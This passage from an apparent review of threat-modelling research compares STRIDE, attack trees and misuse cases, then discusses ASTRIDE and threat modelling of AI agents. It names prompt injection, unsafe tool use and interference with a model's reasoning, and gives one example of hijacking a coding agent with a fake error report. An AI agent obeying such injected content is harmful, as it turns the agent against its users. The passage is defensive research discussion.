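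STRIDE also seemed to improve the students' work in ways these numbers don't measure. Before the analysis, the third-year teams assumed that some form of authentication existed, even though the task required them to specify it. Afterwards they wrote requirements for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and encrypted transmission of login details. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because it comes from four teams and had no control group. But it suggests that a review can be worthwhile even if it misses many threats.

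### Attack trees compared with misuse cases

Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre came closer to testing a difference in starting point. In 2009 they compared attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal, with misuse cases, in which experts start from a system's functions and ask how someone could abuse each one. Both methods rely on brainstorming, and neither uses a checklist like STRIDE's.

According to Scandariato and colleagues, 63 students took part in Opdahl and Sindre's experiment, and the results indicated that attack trees may lead people to identify more threats. The students had no clear preference for either method. But Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so the result doesn't measure precision. For example, if one method produced 30 threats, half of them valid, and the other produced 20, 90% of them valid, the first would find more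 threats but fewer valid ones (15 compared with 18).

*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Kárpáti, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces. Attack trees again tended to help people identify more threats, while misuse cases tended to draw attention to threats from earlier stages of development. The advantage for attack trees is the best evidence in favour of starting from a goal, since it appeared among both students and practitioners. Neither experiment included STRIDE, so the results don't show that attack trees would find more threats than STRIDE.

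### ASTRIDE and the evidence on agents

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) automates threat modelling for AI agents. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and interference with the model's reasoning. The system takes a diagram of an agent's architecture, such as a data flow diagram. Several AI models trained to interpret such diagrams analyse it, and a reasoning model combines their findings into a threat model.

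The new category gives reviewers an obvious place for indirect prompt injection. Automation should also reduce the time STRIDE takes, since a program can go through a long list of questions without slowing down. But it can analyse only what the diagram contains, so it would probably miss threats at any element the designer left out.

Bandara and colleagues conclude from their evaluations that ASTRIDE is accurate, scalable and explainable. Their summary of the results includes no rates for missed threats or false positives and no comparison with attack trees, personas or any other attacker-centred method, so it provides no evidence about which starting point finds more threats.

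The work on MATRA, ATAG and ARC doesn't compare methods directly either, because none of the researchers gave the same agent to separate teams using different methods. Gerritse (2026), in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compared attack–defence trees with attack graphs through an online questionnaire with 36 participants. But the questionnaire tested how well participants understood an attack scenario already drawn for them, so it can't show which notation helps people discover attack scenarios.

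Judging by the older experiments, teams that threat-model AI agents will probably still miss many threats, and their backgrounds will probably still affect what they find. Background may matter even more for agents, because a reviewer who has never heard of prompt injection could follow any of these methods correctly and overlook it. The experiments' figures are less likely to apply to agents. The rate of 1.8 threats per hour, for example, comes from students working by hand with threat trees from 2006, long before anyone attacked a language model through its prompt.

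Researchers who run such an experiment on agents will also have trouble marking the answers. Suppose that in May 2026 a team had suggested that a stranger could hijack a coding agent with a fake error report. If the experts' list didn't include that attack, the researchers would have counted it as a false positive, a month before Tenet showed that it worked.
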